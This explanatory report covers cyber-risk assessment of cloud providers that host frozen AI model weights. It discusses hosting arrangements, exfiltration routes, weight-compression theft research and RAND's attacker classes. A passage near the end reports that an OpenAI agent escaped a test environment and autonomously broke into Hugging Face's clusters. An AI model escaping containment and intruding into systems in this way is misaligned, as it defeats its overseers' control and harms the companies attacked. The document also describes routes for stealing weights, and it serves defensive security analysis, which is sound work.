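# Cyber-risk assessment of cloud providers hosting frozen AI model weights

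## What frozen weights are and how cloud providers come to hold them

A company that trains an AI model rarely owns all the machines the model runs on. It rents machines from cloud providers or gives a provider a copy of the model to sell, so the finished model sits on hardware that the provider owns and guards. A cyber-risk assessment of such a provider is a structured judgement of how likely somebody is to copy the model off those machines, how much harm the copy could do, and how much the provider's safeguards reduce the risk. The company that trained the model is the *model developer*, the cloud provider that stores or runs it is the *host*, and *exfiltration* is the unauthorised copying of data out of the systems meant to contain it.

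### Weights and the size of the file

The asset at risk is a file of numbers called weights. A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through a long fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The standard study of weight theft, by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), uses "weights" for every parameter a model learns this way. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

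The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion weights take up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte each, 2 TB at two bytes, and 500 gigabytes (GB) at half a byte. Engineers often choose smaller formats to save memory and accept some loss of accuracy. An assessor therefore needs to know both the number of weights and their format. If a host keeps a model in several formats, a thief has to move only the smallest one. Developers of leading models seldom publish either figure. In 2024, RAND used outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 to put the largest models in the terabytes. It expected them to grow, which it thought would make theft easier to notice or prevent.

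Size also determines how many machines hold the weights. An accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs AI models, holds the weights in its own memory. If each accelerator has 100 GB available for weights, a 1 TB model needs ten of them working together, and a host that devotes 10,000 accelerators to the model runs a thousand complete copies.

### What "frozen" means

Frozen weights are model weights that are finished and no longer change. In its documentation page *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits to not updating the weights behind an existing model identifier and to releasing improved versions under new ones. The software around the weights can still change, including the router that sends requests to machines, the safety classifiers that screen for misuse, and the sampling logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities.

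Frozen weights stay the same from the day the host receives them until the developer withdraws them, so a copy stolen in the last week is as good as one stolen in the first. The systems around the weights keep changing, and a finding about those systems can go out of date even though the weights have not changed. Freezing also means that different hosts hold the same weights. Anthropic has told its customers that model snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform. A thief needs to succeed against only one host, so the weights are no safer than they are at the least secure one.

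*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts weights in training with weights in deployment. During training, the values change continuously and stay within a small number of tightly managed clusters. Once the developer starts to serve the model, it copies the finished weights to many places, often on other companies' hardware, and loads them into accelerator memory when the service starts. The weights stay there for long periods, and the chips read them for every request but never modify them, so an intruder has a fixed target and plenty of time.

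The stages can overlap. The last version that a training run saves may effectively be the finished model, and both stages can run on the same machines. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Claude was running on a million Amazon-designed chips spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of them answered requests, but Anthropic switched some to training in the evenings and paused the training runs by day, when demand rose.

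Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND leaves these "open" models out of its analysis because securing particular copies of a public file achieves nothing. The same is true after a leak, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Published weights still need integrity, meaning assurance that nobody has altered them, because an intruder who swapped a doctored file into a host's systems could change the model's behaviour for everyone who used it there. The usual check is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. If even one weight changes, the fingerprint no longer matches the one the developer published. A hash does not stop copying, so it is of little use against theft.

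### How the weights reach a host

Developers go to cloud providers mainly for chips. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, the leading AI companies have partnered with these providers to secure access to the newest computing hardware. One developer can use several hosts. Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing lists commitments of at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Another article in the same paper, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, reports up to $120.5 billion more for capacity from SpaceX's AI arm, a rival developer. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal reporter on another $86 billion at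 most for Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller clouds that specialise in AI. The Atlantic Council warns that such newer providers may lack the mature security operations of the established ones.

A cloud provider that rents computing power to a developer may not hold finished weights, since developers also rent hardware for training and research. The assessor has to ask which models the provider holds, in how many copies, and under which of four arrangements.

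The developer may rent the machines and run the model itself. The host owns the buildings, servers and networks, and the developer operates the software that answers requests. Jain and colleagues write that the developer usually controls a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that runs on a physical one) and the programs and drivers inside it, while the host controls the hardware underneath, the connections between chips and the neighbouring machines. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes one such option as an "Anthropic-operated service running on Azure infrastructure", Azure being Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a similar division on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in which AWS checks the customer's identity and handles the billing, and Anthropic runs the model. The location still needs checking, because Anthropic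 reserves the right to process requests outside AWS for customer workspaces created before 18 September 2026.

In a managed model service, such as Amazon's Bedrock, the host also runs the model. AWS's *Data protection* describes a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. After the developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into those accounts, which AWS's Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer cannot enter them or see the logs. As AWS says, this protects customers' prompts, but it also means that a developer who suspected a theft from one of these accounts would depend on AWS to look for it.

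Microsoft similarly hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, where they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. InfoQ (2026) quotes an engineer who expects German companies to approve these models much more readily than Claude on Azure, because Anthropic remains the operator of Claude. A buyer worried about its records has reason to want as few companies as possible handling them. For a developer worried about its weights, the same arrangement means giving up control of the software, logs and access rights as well as the hardware.

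A cloud provider's model catalogue doesn't reliably show which weights the provider holds. Microsoft's catalogue lists every Claude model that Foundry offers, but the most capable families, Fable and Mythos, are available there only in a version that runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. An assessor would therefore find no Fable weights in that Azure service, but would find them in AWS, which serves Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 through Bedrock.

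A developer can also place a copy in a customer's or a government's own cloud. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a product that lets customers run Google's Gemini models on their own premises, on hardware configurations that Google has certified. The customer then has physical possession of machines containing Google's secret model weights. Google runs the model inside confidential virtual machines, which rely on confidential computing, a form of hardware isolation meant to keep a machine's operator from reading what runs on it. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists both the model weights and customers' prompts as data to protect this way.

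Governments can go further and cut the machines off from the internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model after moving to a classified network. OpenAI had earlier agreed to work with Microsoft to deploy a model there for scientists from three national laboratories. Isolation removes many routes by which an outsider might reach the weights, but it also leaves the developer relying on the laboratory's staff and procedures.

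Finally, a host may keep a stored copy that nobody is running: a backup, a master file from which new machines load the model, a version awaiting release, or one the developer has retired. Withdrawing a model from sale does not delete the file. Stored copies are the easiest to encrypt, but much of their protection depends on who can use the key. On Bedrock, a customer that adapts a model with its own training examples can encrypt the result with a key it manages. AWS then creates a grant that lets Bedrock use that key, so managing the key does not by itself keep the host out. Microsoft encrypts customers' adapted models at rest "when not deployed for inferencing", so a copy that is answering requests needs other protection.

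| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who runs the model | What the developer has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Host | Developer | The host's hardware, network and staff |
| Managed model service | Host | Host | All of that, plus the host's software, logs and access rules |
| Copy in a customer's or government's own cloud | Usually the customer or government | The customer's staff, or software that the developer supplies | The customer's premises and staff, and any hardware isolation |
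| Stored copy | Host | Nobody | The storage system, and everyone who can use the key |

### Who answers for what

Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under a principle called shared responsibility. For Bedrock, AWS says that it protects the infrastructure that runs its cloud, while the customer keeps control of the content it puts there and configures the services it uses. The division depends on the arrangement. If someone discovers a flaw in the software that serves a model, the developer has to fix it on rented machines, and the host has to fix it in a managed service. The host has to fix a flaw in the building's locks in both cases.

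Hosting a model involves three parties, whereas explanations of the principle usually assume two, a host and a customer who stores records with it. The developer is the host's customer, because it rents the machines or entrusts the host with its product. The end users, the people and companies who use the model, are often customers of both. Somebody who signs up for Anthropic's service on AWS accepts Anthropic's licence agreement, AWS's customer agreement and privacy notice, and Anthropic's commercial terms. The cloud company bills the end user, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The Hindustan Times reported that sales of this kind brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

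The division of responsibility that AWS publishes for Bedrock covers the end user and the end user's content. It does not show who must do what to keep the developer's weights from leaking, so an assessor has to look for that in the agreement between developer and host. The developer and host may have different interests, since a host that trains its own models is also storing a competitor's product. In its filing, Anthropic describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

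### The assessor's terms

A *control* is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that somebody can check. For example, a rule that two named employees must approve any request to read the weights is a control if records show whether people follow it.

A *framework* is a published set of controls against which assessors judge an organisation. Most systems do not need every control, so a framework may define *baselines*, which are the subsets of controls required at each level of impact. Impact is the harm that a breach would cause.

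An *independent assessor* is a person or firm, separate from the organisation under examination, who gathers evidence that the controls exist and work. The host may well be paying for the assessment, so it is worth asking how independent the assessor is.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the controls in place. The two-person rule stops one dishonest employee, but not two who cooperate or an intruder who has taken over both accounts. Someone then has to decide whether to accept that risk, pay for another control, or keep the weights off that host.

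## How frozen weights differ from customer data

Cloud providers have long protected *customer data*, the records, files and prompts that customers give them. Weights are also files, so a host can store them on the same disks under the same security rules. Whether those rules suit weights depends on how weights differ from customer data. Two break-ins at one AI host in October 2026 are useful for comparing them, because the intruders reached both kinds of file.

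In early October, somebody used internal credentials at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for more than 10,000 businesses, to get into customers' accounts. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company found that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Secrets here are the passwords and digital keys that give people and programs access to other systems. Later that month, an intruder broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts some of Fireworks' machines and reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

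### The two compared

| Property | Customer data | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | A main copy, with a few duplicates and backups | One for each group of accelerators that serves the model, sometimes thousands across several hosts, all identical |
| Size | Often kilobytes per record | Gigabytes for a small model, terabytes for the largest |
| Who may read them | The customer, its staff and users, and many programs | The software that loads them onto accelerators, and a few engineers |
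| Value of a partial theft | Roughly in proportion, since each record is useful alone | Little until the copy is nearly complete |
| How long the value lasts | Minutes for a login code, a lifetime for a medical history | Until the developer publishes the model or it no longer matters who has it |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the people and businesses that the records describe | The developer and, if the model is dangerous, the public |
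| What can be done after a breach | Reset passwords, replace cards, warn people | Prevent further copying and perhaps trace the stolen copy, but not recall it |

Frozen weights can take up far more storage than customer data. Uber was a Fireworks customer, and Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports 7,870 affected drivers in three American states. If each driver's details take up a kilobyte, the total is less than 8 MB. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, takes up 1.5 TB, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, which is roughly 190,000 times as much.

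Half a customer database is worth about half as much to a thief as all of it, but a copy of a language model with half its layers missing is close to useless, because each layer takes the previous layer's results as its input. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes without testing that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one. This assumption holds better for missing weights than for imprecise ones, because a complete copy with every weight coarsely rounded can work nearly as well as the original.

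The commercial value of weights falls as better models appear, but the harm people could do with them may not fall as fast. A host therefore still has to guard a model that the developer has withdrawn from sale. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of European law, notes that the EU's Code of Practice for advanced models emphasises preventing unauthorised copying until the developer publishes the model or securely deletes it. If several hosts hold the model, secure deletion means deleting every host's copies.

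Leaked customer records often contain the information a company needs to find and warn the victims. A theft of weights harms the developer first. Jain and colleagues point out that a competitor could run or adapt the stolen model at negligible extra cost, without having paid for its training. If the model is dangerous, the theft also endangers people who never dealt with the developer or the host and whom nobody can identify in advance. Neither company would bear all of that harm, so neither has a commercial reason to spend as much on protection as the total risk would justify. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes, among other measures, public investment in security that single companies cannot justify commercially. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies, and they disclose that Irregular could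 profit from their recommendations.

### Why the usual breach response fails

After a theft of customer data, the host shuts out the intruder, replaces anything the thief could reuse, and tells the people affected. Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials and notified affected customers. Notion, which makes workplace software, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted all its data there (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Uber offered its drivers free identity-theft and credit monitoring (TechRadar, *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*).

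These steps help because a thief usually has to use customer data before it causes harm, which gives the victims a chance to intervene. A stolen password stops working after a reset, and a bank that knows about the theft can check a loan application in a driver's name more carefully. Even for customer data, the remedy is incomplete, because a driver's date of birth can't be changed.

Stolen weights cannot be reset as passwords can. Cybernews reported that the Fireworks intruders also compromised the model weights of certain customers. New credentials would stop the intruders from returning for more, but any weights they had already copied would still work. Deleting the copy at Fireworks would only deprive its owner of it. Late discovery makes the problem worse. Fireworks at first reported no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets, as TechRadar noted, and corrected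 this in a later update.

Stealing access to a model is easier to reverse than stealing its weights. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who steal the digital keys that businesses use to reach hosted models, then resell the access. One of them made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. The resale service this thief supplied has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked the keys. The criminals never held the weights, so every request still went to machines that the developer or host controlled, where the operator could log, filter or block it.

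A thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines, out of the developer's sight. RAND lists only two other requirements, the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the arrangement of the model's calculations, which a thief might work out from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). By comparison, it cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

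Someone who steals a model's weights may be able to use it without the developer's safeguards. Safety classifiers are separate programs, so they are not included in the weights. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is included, but whoever holds the weights can weaken it with further training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights carry risks similar to those of published ones, potentially without any of the mitigations, and thieves face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

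The developer can still sue a company that openly sells the stolen model, though this is little use against a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. It can also try to learn where the copy came from. Brown and colleagues hid a signature in a model's weights that could record which server a copy was on and when. They could still read it without error after training the model further, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A developer with three hosts could use such a signature to identify which one had lost the file, and it could help in court.

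A host can prevent most of the harm only while a thief is still copying the weights. If it notices when the thief has a tenth of a large model, it can cut the connection and leave the thief with very little. An assessor should ask how quickly the host would detect the copying and who has the authority to shut down a paid service outside working hours. The assessor should also check that the response plan starts with stopping the copying, since notifying people first would take too long.

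### Frozen weights and weights in training

Frozen weights are more exposed than weights in training because they are copied widely and stay in accelerator memory for a long time, as Jain and colleagues describe. They also sit in that memory in readable form. On the chips the researchers describe, confidential computing restricts who can read the memory but does not encrypt its contents.

Frozen weights also help an intruder who can capture only fragments at a time. Because the weights do not change, the intruder can fit together fragments captured weeks apart. During training, the weights keep changing, so fragments captured on different days do not match.

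A host could try to remove this advantage by regularly transforming the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that fragments from different days no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues tested such a scheme and could undo the transformation for a single layer with little computation, but recovering an entire model that way seemed much harder. The scheme might therefore hinder thieves, but it is too uncertain for a host to rely on.

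The comparison with training is based on how the systems work, because Jain and colleagues have no count of thefts from models in training or in service. They studied only models in service and left defences for training to later work. Unfinished models may be easier to steal in some respects. A training run regularly saves its progress to disk so that it can resume after a fault, and each saved version is a fixed file. Researchers also need to open, compare and alter models in development, while hardly anybody needs to open a finished one.

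The Fireworks case also supports this. "Incomplete models" probably means models that had not finished training, and Greig reported that the intruder in the second break-in reached development machines. Frozen weights are exposed in more places and for longer, but more people may be able to reach development copies. An assessor who looks only at the machines that answer requests could miss development machines, which may be easier to attack.

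### Why weights may be easier to guard

A customer's employees need to read, edit and download data and send it to other software all day. When one of them exports ten thousand records, the host cannot easily tell whether they are preparing a quarterly report or stealing the data. Rules strict enough to prevent every theft would also keep the customer from working.

RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weight file. Engineers can start a model, query it and measure its speed without opening the weights, so a host can deny direct access to them by default and investigate every exception. Because frozen weights do not change, the host can also keep a list of authorised copies and treat any other copy as a warning sign.

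A server running a model is also predictable because, as Brown and colleagues note, it only takes in requests and sends out answers in a consistent format. A host can check outgoing traffic against that format and cap its volume. Under a tight cap, a file of several terabytes would take a long time to copy out. A similar cap would do little to protect a customer database, because a thief could take the most valuable records in the first few seconds.

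These advantages have limits. Weights seldom need to leave the data centre, but they move within it whenever new machines start up, and a host running a thousand copies has at least a thousand legitimate loadings to record. The server also needs a permanent outside connection, since customers expect answers at any hour. Brown and colleagues warn that demand on such a server varies so much that an intruder's activity could look like an ordinary busy period. Checking outgoing traffic can also conflict with customers' privacy, because most of it is answers to their prompts.

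Compression weakens the protection that size gives. Brown and colleagues compressed a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, far more than hosts normally do, then trained it briefly to repair the damage. At 1.15 bits per weight, which they describe as sixteenfold compression, the repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model that started from random numbers and got the same repair training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

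The results were weaker for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, which fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight after a much shorter repair. The paper also suggests that compression of 100 times or more may be possible for bigger models, but for Llama 3 70B, the biggest one tried, it reports only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not full tests of what the model could still do. A thief would also have to compress the weights on the host's own machines, where somebody might notice.

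Even so, a host should not assume that a thief must move the whole file. In the paper's example, compressing a 3.6 TB model 32-fold leaves about 113 GB. That is still about 14,000 times the size of the Uber driver data, but the compression could shorten the theft from months to days.

Public evidence does not settle how well hosts have protected model weights so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts leaks of models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and the Fireworks break-ins came later. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good protection, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never find out.

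### A small model and a large one

An insurer might take a published model with eight billion weights, train it further on its own claims files (*fine-tuning*) so that it can sort new claims, and have a host run it on one accelerator. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 16 GB. The insurer's own part may be much smaller, because a common method of fine-tuning leaves the public weights unchanged and saves the adjustments in a separate file, often less than 1 GB.

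Most of the arguments that weights are easy to guard don't apply to this small model. The file is no bigger than an ordinary backup, and several of the insurer's staff may have good reason to download it. The model is also more likely than a large one to share a machine with other customers' programs, since, as Jain and colleagues note, large models usually need whole machines. A stolen copy could not be recovered, as with any other model.

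The theft would nevertheless do limited harm. The thief would have a program that sorts one insurer's paperwork, and the insurer would still have its own copy. The more serious loss might be the claims files used to train the model, because researchers can sometimes recover such records from a model. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) sets out the legal debate on this. Nolte, Finck and Meding argue that a language model is itself personal data if people could extract memorised personal data from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. Arga e Lima thinks this depends on who holds the model and what means they have.

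Ordinary customer-data protection is enough for this model if the host and the insurer guard its weights as carefully as the most sensitive file used to train it. That means encrypting the weights in storage, limiting access to named staff, reviewing the logs, and quickly replacing stolen credentials. If the weights leaked, the insurer could warn the claimants as it would if the training files had leaked.

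The answer would change if the insurer had fine-tuned a secret model through a managed service. If the host stores the complete fine-tuned model, the file contains nearly everything in the developer's original and needs the same protection, even though it belongs to a small customer's project.

A leading developer's largest model, by contrast, may have thousands of identical copies on several hosts, and it cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects such models to attract everyone from amateur hackers to governments, and cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Attackers with those resources can compress the file, wait for months and pay for the hardware to run it. That hardware need not be specialised, since some developers report running Kimi K3 on clusters of consumer GPUs.

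Unlike the insurer's model, this one also has a huge file, dedicated machines and very few legitimate readers. These help the host only if it builds its protections around them. A storage system set up for customer data will let an authorised account read a 2 TB file of weights as it would a spreadsheet, and will alert nobody unless someone has written a rule for it. The largest models need protections designed for weights in addition to the ordinary ones.

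The choice between the two standards depends mainly on what a permanent leak would do. Ordinary customer-data protection is enough if the owner could tolerate a leak, nobody else would be endangered, and the file contains no other company's secrets. Size alone does not decide the choice, because a model trained for work with dangerous viruses could be as small as the insurer's and do far more harm if stolen. A cap on outgoing traffic would delay the theft of such a small model much less than that of a terabyte model, so the host would have to put more effort into controlling which people and programs can read the file.

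## The routes by which weights could leave a cloud host

Frozen weights still move between systems. They reach the host over a network, go into storage, pass through server memory into accelerators, and leave copies in backups. Different people and programs can read the file at each stage, so an assessor needs to trace a copy from delivery to deletion before judging whether any one safeguard is enough.

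### From upload to disposal

The developer first sends the finished weights to the host. At this stage, the developer's release engineers and whoever controls the destination storage can access them. The weights could leak if the connection is unencrypted, an engineer leaves a temporary copy behind, or the upload goes to the wrong place.

*Pickle in the Middle* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in the upload software for Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for training and running models. Two versions of the software picked a default storage location with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An outsider who had already claimed the name would have received the customer's model without needing access to the customer's account. Google finished fixing the flaw about six weeks after Unit 42 reported it. Unit 42 tried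 the attack only on its own test systems. The attack would have worked only on customers who relied on the default location and had not used it in that region before. A leading developer probably delivers its weights to a host through a private arrangement, which this flaw may not have affected.

Stored weights are accessible to the host's storage administrators and to every account with permission to read them, including many *service accounts*, which programs use to log in. The usual failure is that an account has broader permissions than its job requires. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* demonstrated this on Vertex AI in 2024. The researchers deployed a doctored model in a test project and found that its service account could read the storage of every other model deployed there. They copied those models and the adapters of fine-tuned language models (separate files that hold the adjustments from fine-tuning),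 even though Google's control panel had disabled the export button for the language models. An assessor should therefore test what an account can read, even if the control panel blocks export.

Google has fixed this flaw too. All the models in the test belonged to one customer, the researchers themselves, and they did not report copying Google's underlying language model. Such a flaw is a greater risk to an insurer that keeps several fine-tuned models in one project than to a developer whose weights sit in a separate account.

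Hosts normally encrypt stored files, which makes the decryption key as sensitive as the weights. The staff who run the key service can reach the key or change who may use it, and any program that loads the model must be able to request decryption. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk, but not if someone takes over an authorised account, because the storage service decrypts the file for that account. The key itself can also leak, for example if an engineer saves it beside the file.

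When a new server starts, it fetches the weights, decrypts them and passes them through its memory to the accelerators. Software on the server can read the weights in that memory. Without hardware isolation, the host's software that runs virtual machines can read them too. Jain and colleagues describe the transfers from server to accelerator as unencrypted in ordinary deployments. They cite the Hermes experiment, in which researchers reconstructed a neural network without loss purely by recording this traffic.

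The weights then stay in accelerator memory. Jain and colleagues identify three positions from which an outsider might reach them: another machine on the host's network, another customer's accelerator on the same high-speed links, and physical contact with the server. For the first, they cite an experiment in which a machine that took no part in the service copied accelerator memory at high speed without interrupting the service. For the second, they argue only that a neighbouring accelerator has "potential visibility" into the memory. They also propose a defence against these attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

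Backup software and engineers diagnosing faults make further copies of the weights, which people may not recognize as the model. For example, a server that crashes may write the contents of its memory to disk for later inspection. These copies are exposed if they are stored under looser access rules than the original. Logs rarely contain weights, but they can help a thief find them. Unit 42 could use the credentials taken in the 2026 test to read logs that listed other active deployments and the clusters running them. Logs also record who opened the weight file, so an intruder who can alter them can hide a theft.

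After the developer retires a model, copies may remain on failed drives awaiting destruction, within reach of the host's technicians and disposal contractors. The host also has to clear the memory of accelerators before passing them to the next customer. It can destroy the encryption key to make every file encrypted with it unreadable, but this protects the weights only if nobody has kept another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights.

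### RAND's list of routes and attackers

Following the file shows where it is exposed, but not who could exploit that exposure. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* is the usual starting point for that question. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine categories, and rates how likely five classes of attacker are to succeed with each vector.

The classes, OC1 to OC5, measure the *operational capacity* behind an attack, meaning its people, time, money and existing infrastructure. Each class describes an operation, so a capable group of hackers counts as OC2 when it scans thousands of companies for easy openings and may count as OC3 when it spends months on one target. The last column below counts the vectors on which RAND gives a class more than a 60% chance of success.

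| Class | Roughly comparable to | Vectors above 60%, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 0 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources but real access | 13 |
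| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people in various professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | 18 |
| OC5, those institutions' top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | 29 |

RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. It puts insiders in OC3 with well-known criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, although the two need partly different safeguards. The insiders in this class include technicians at the host who have never hacked anything.

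Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table shows one vector from each category, chosen for its relevance to cloud hosts.

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Attacking software that lacks an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
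| Compromising credentials (4) | Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Obtaining a secret on which the system depends | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Side channels, such as signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
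| Physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with services or equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain, so its scores are not the chance that the weights will be stolen. If a theft takes three independent steps and the attacker has a 70% chance at each, the whole theft has about a 34% chance. The scores can also understate the danger, because they describe a single operation and an attacker may try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each have an 89% chance of at least one success.

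### How much the scores can bear

RAND based the scores on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and two specialists in insider threats. The rest were security experts from industry and former staff of leading AI organisations. The researchers collected initial scores, showed the experts the provisional results and then held workshops to debate them.

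Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of opinion rather than an average. RAND also discarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a type of attacker could not do something it had already done.

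RAND's summary counts vary. One passage describes eight vectors as out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, another describes about a dozen as feasible only for states, and the table gives nine. An assessor can use the scores to rank concerns, but should not multiply them and present the result as a measured probability.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and the three weaker classes of attacker, but their views varied widely on physical access, suppliers, recruited insiders and the strongest states. Placing a model with a cloud provider adds exposure through another company's buildings, suppliers and staff, so the scores are least settled for the routes that matter most when assessing a host.

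RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with only commonly available protections. A major cloud provider should be harder to break into, so RAND's scores for ordinary digital attacks are probably too high for it. But it has many more employees, suppliers and sites, which create more opportunities for bribery and supply-chain attacks.

The researchers thought they might be underestimating the threat. Only some attacks become known, and states use methods for years before outsiders discover them. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so an estimate that assumes an attack is built from scratch overstates their costs.

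The scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that seven of the vectors could change very quickly, including deceiving staff and exploiting machine-learning software. It gave no such warning about finding unknown software flaws, where it scored amateurs at 1. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could find such flaws. The classes may be shifting too, because they measure effort in people and weeks, and AI agents can do part of the work.

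Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into the company, which stores and distributes AI models, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The intruder turned out to be an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test environment.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, still uses the five classes, applies them to the theft of research ideas, and lists 44 vectors. An assessor can reasonably keep the classes as a common vocabulary while treating the 2024 scores for the weaker attackers as minimums.

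### Routes that come with hosting

Many of the 38 vectors would also threaten a developer that kept its weights in its own building. Using a host creates or greatly increases the risks from other customers, the host's staff, its management systems and physical access to its machines.

A host's other customers, or *tenants*, may run programs on nearby or shared hardware. A large model usually fills whole machines, so another tenant's program seldom runs on the same server, but tenants may still share networks, storage services and, in some clusters, the links between accelerators. Neither of Unit 42's tests showed one tenant using its own account to read another's models directly. In the 2026 test, which came closer, an outsider's code ran inside the victim's part of the service and could read the victim's other deployed models. An assessor should ask which systems the model shares with other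 tenants, as well as whether it has dedicated servers.

The host's staff include the administrators of storage, keys and virtual machines, and the technicians who handle the hardware. The developer did not hire these people and usually cannot vet them. RAND gives OC3 a 60–80% chance of success by bribery or extortion, but only 40–60% by physically reaching sensitive systems. It treats planting a candidate in a job as a method for states, with a 40–60% chance of success at OC4 and more than 80% at OC5. Experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, though they disagreed about much else. A few people with wide access may matter more than a large workforce without it, so the useful figure is the number of employees who could read the weights without a colleague's approval.

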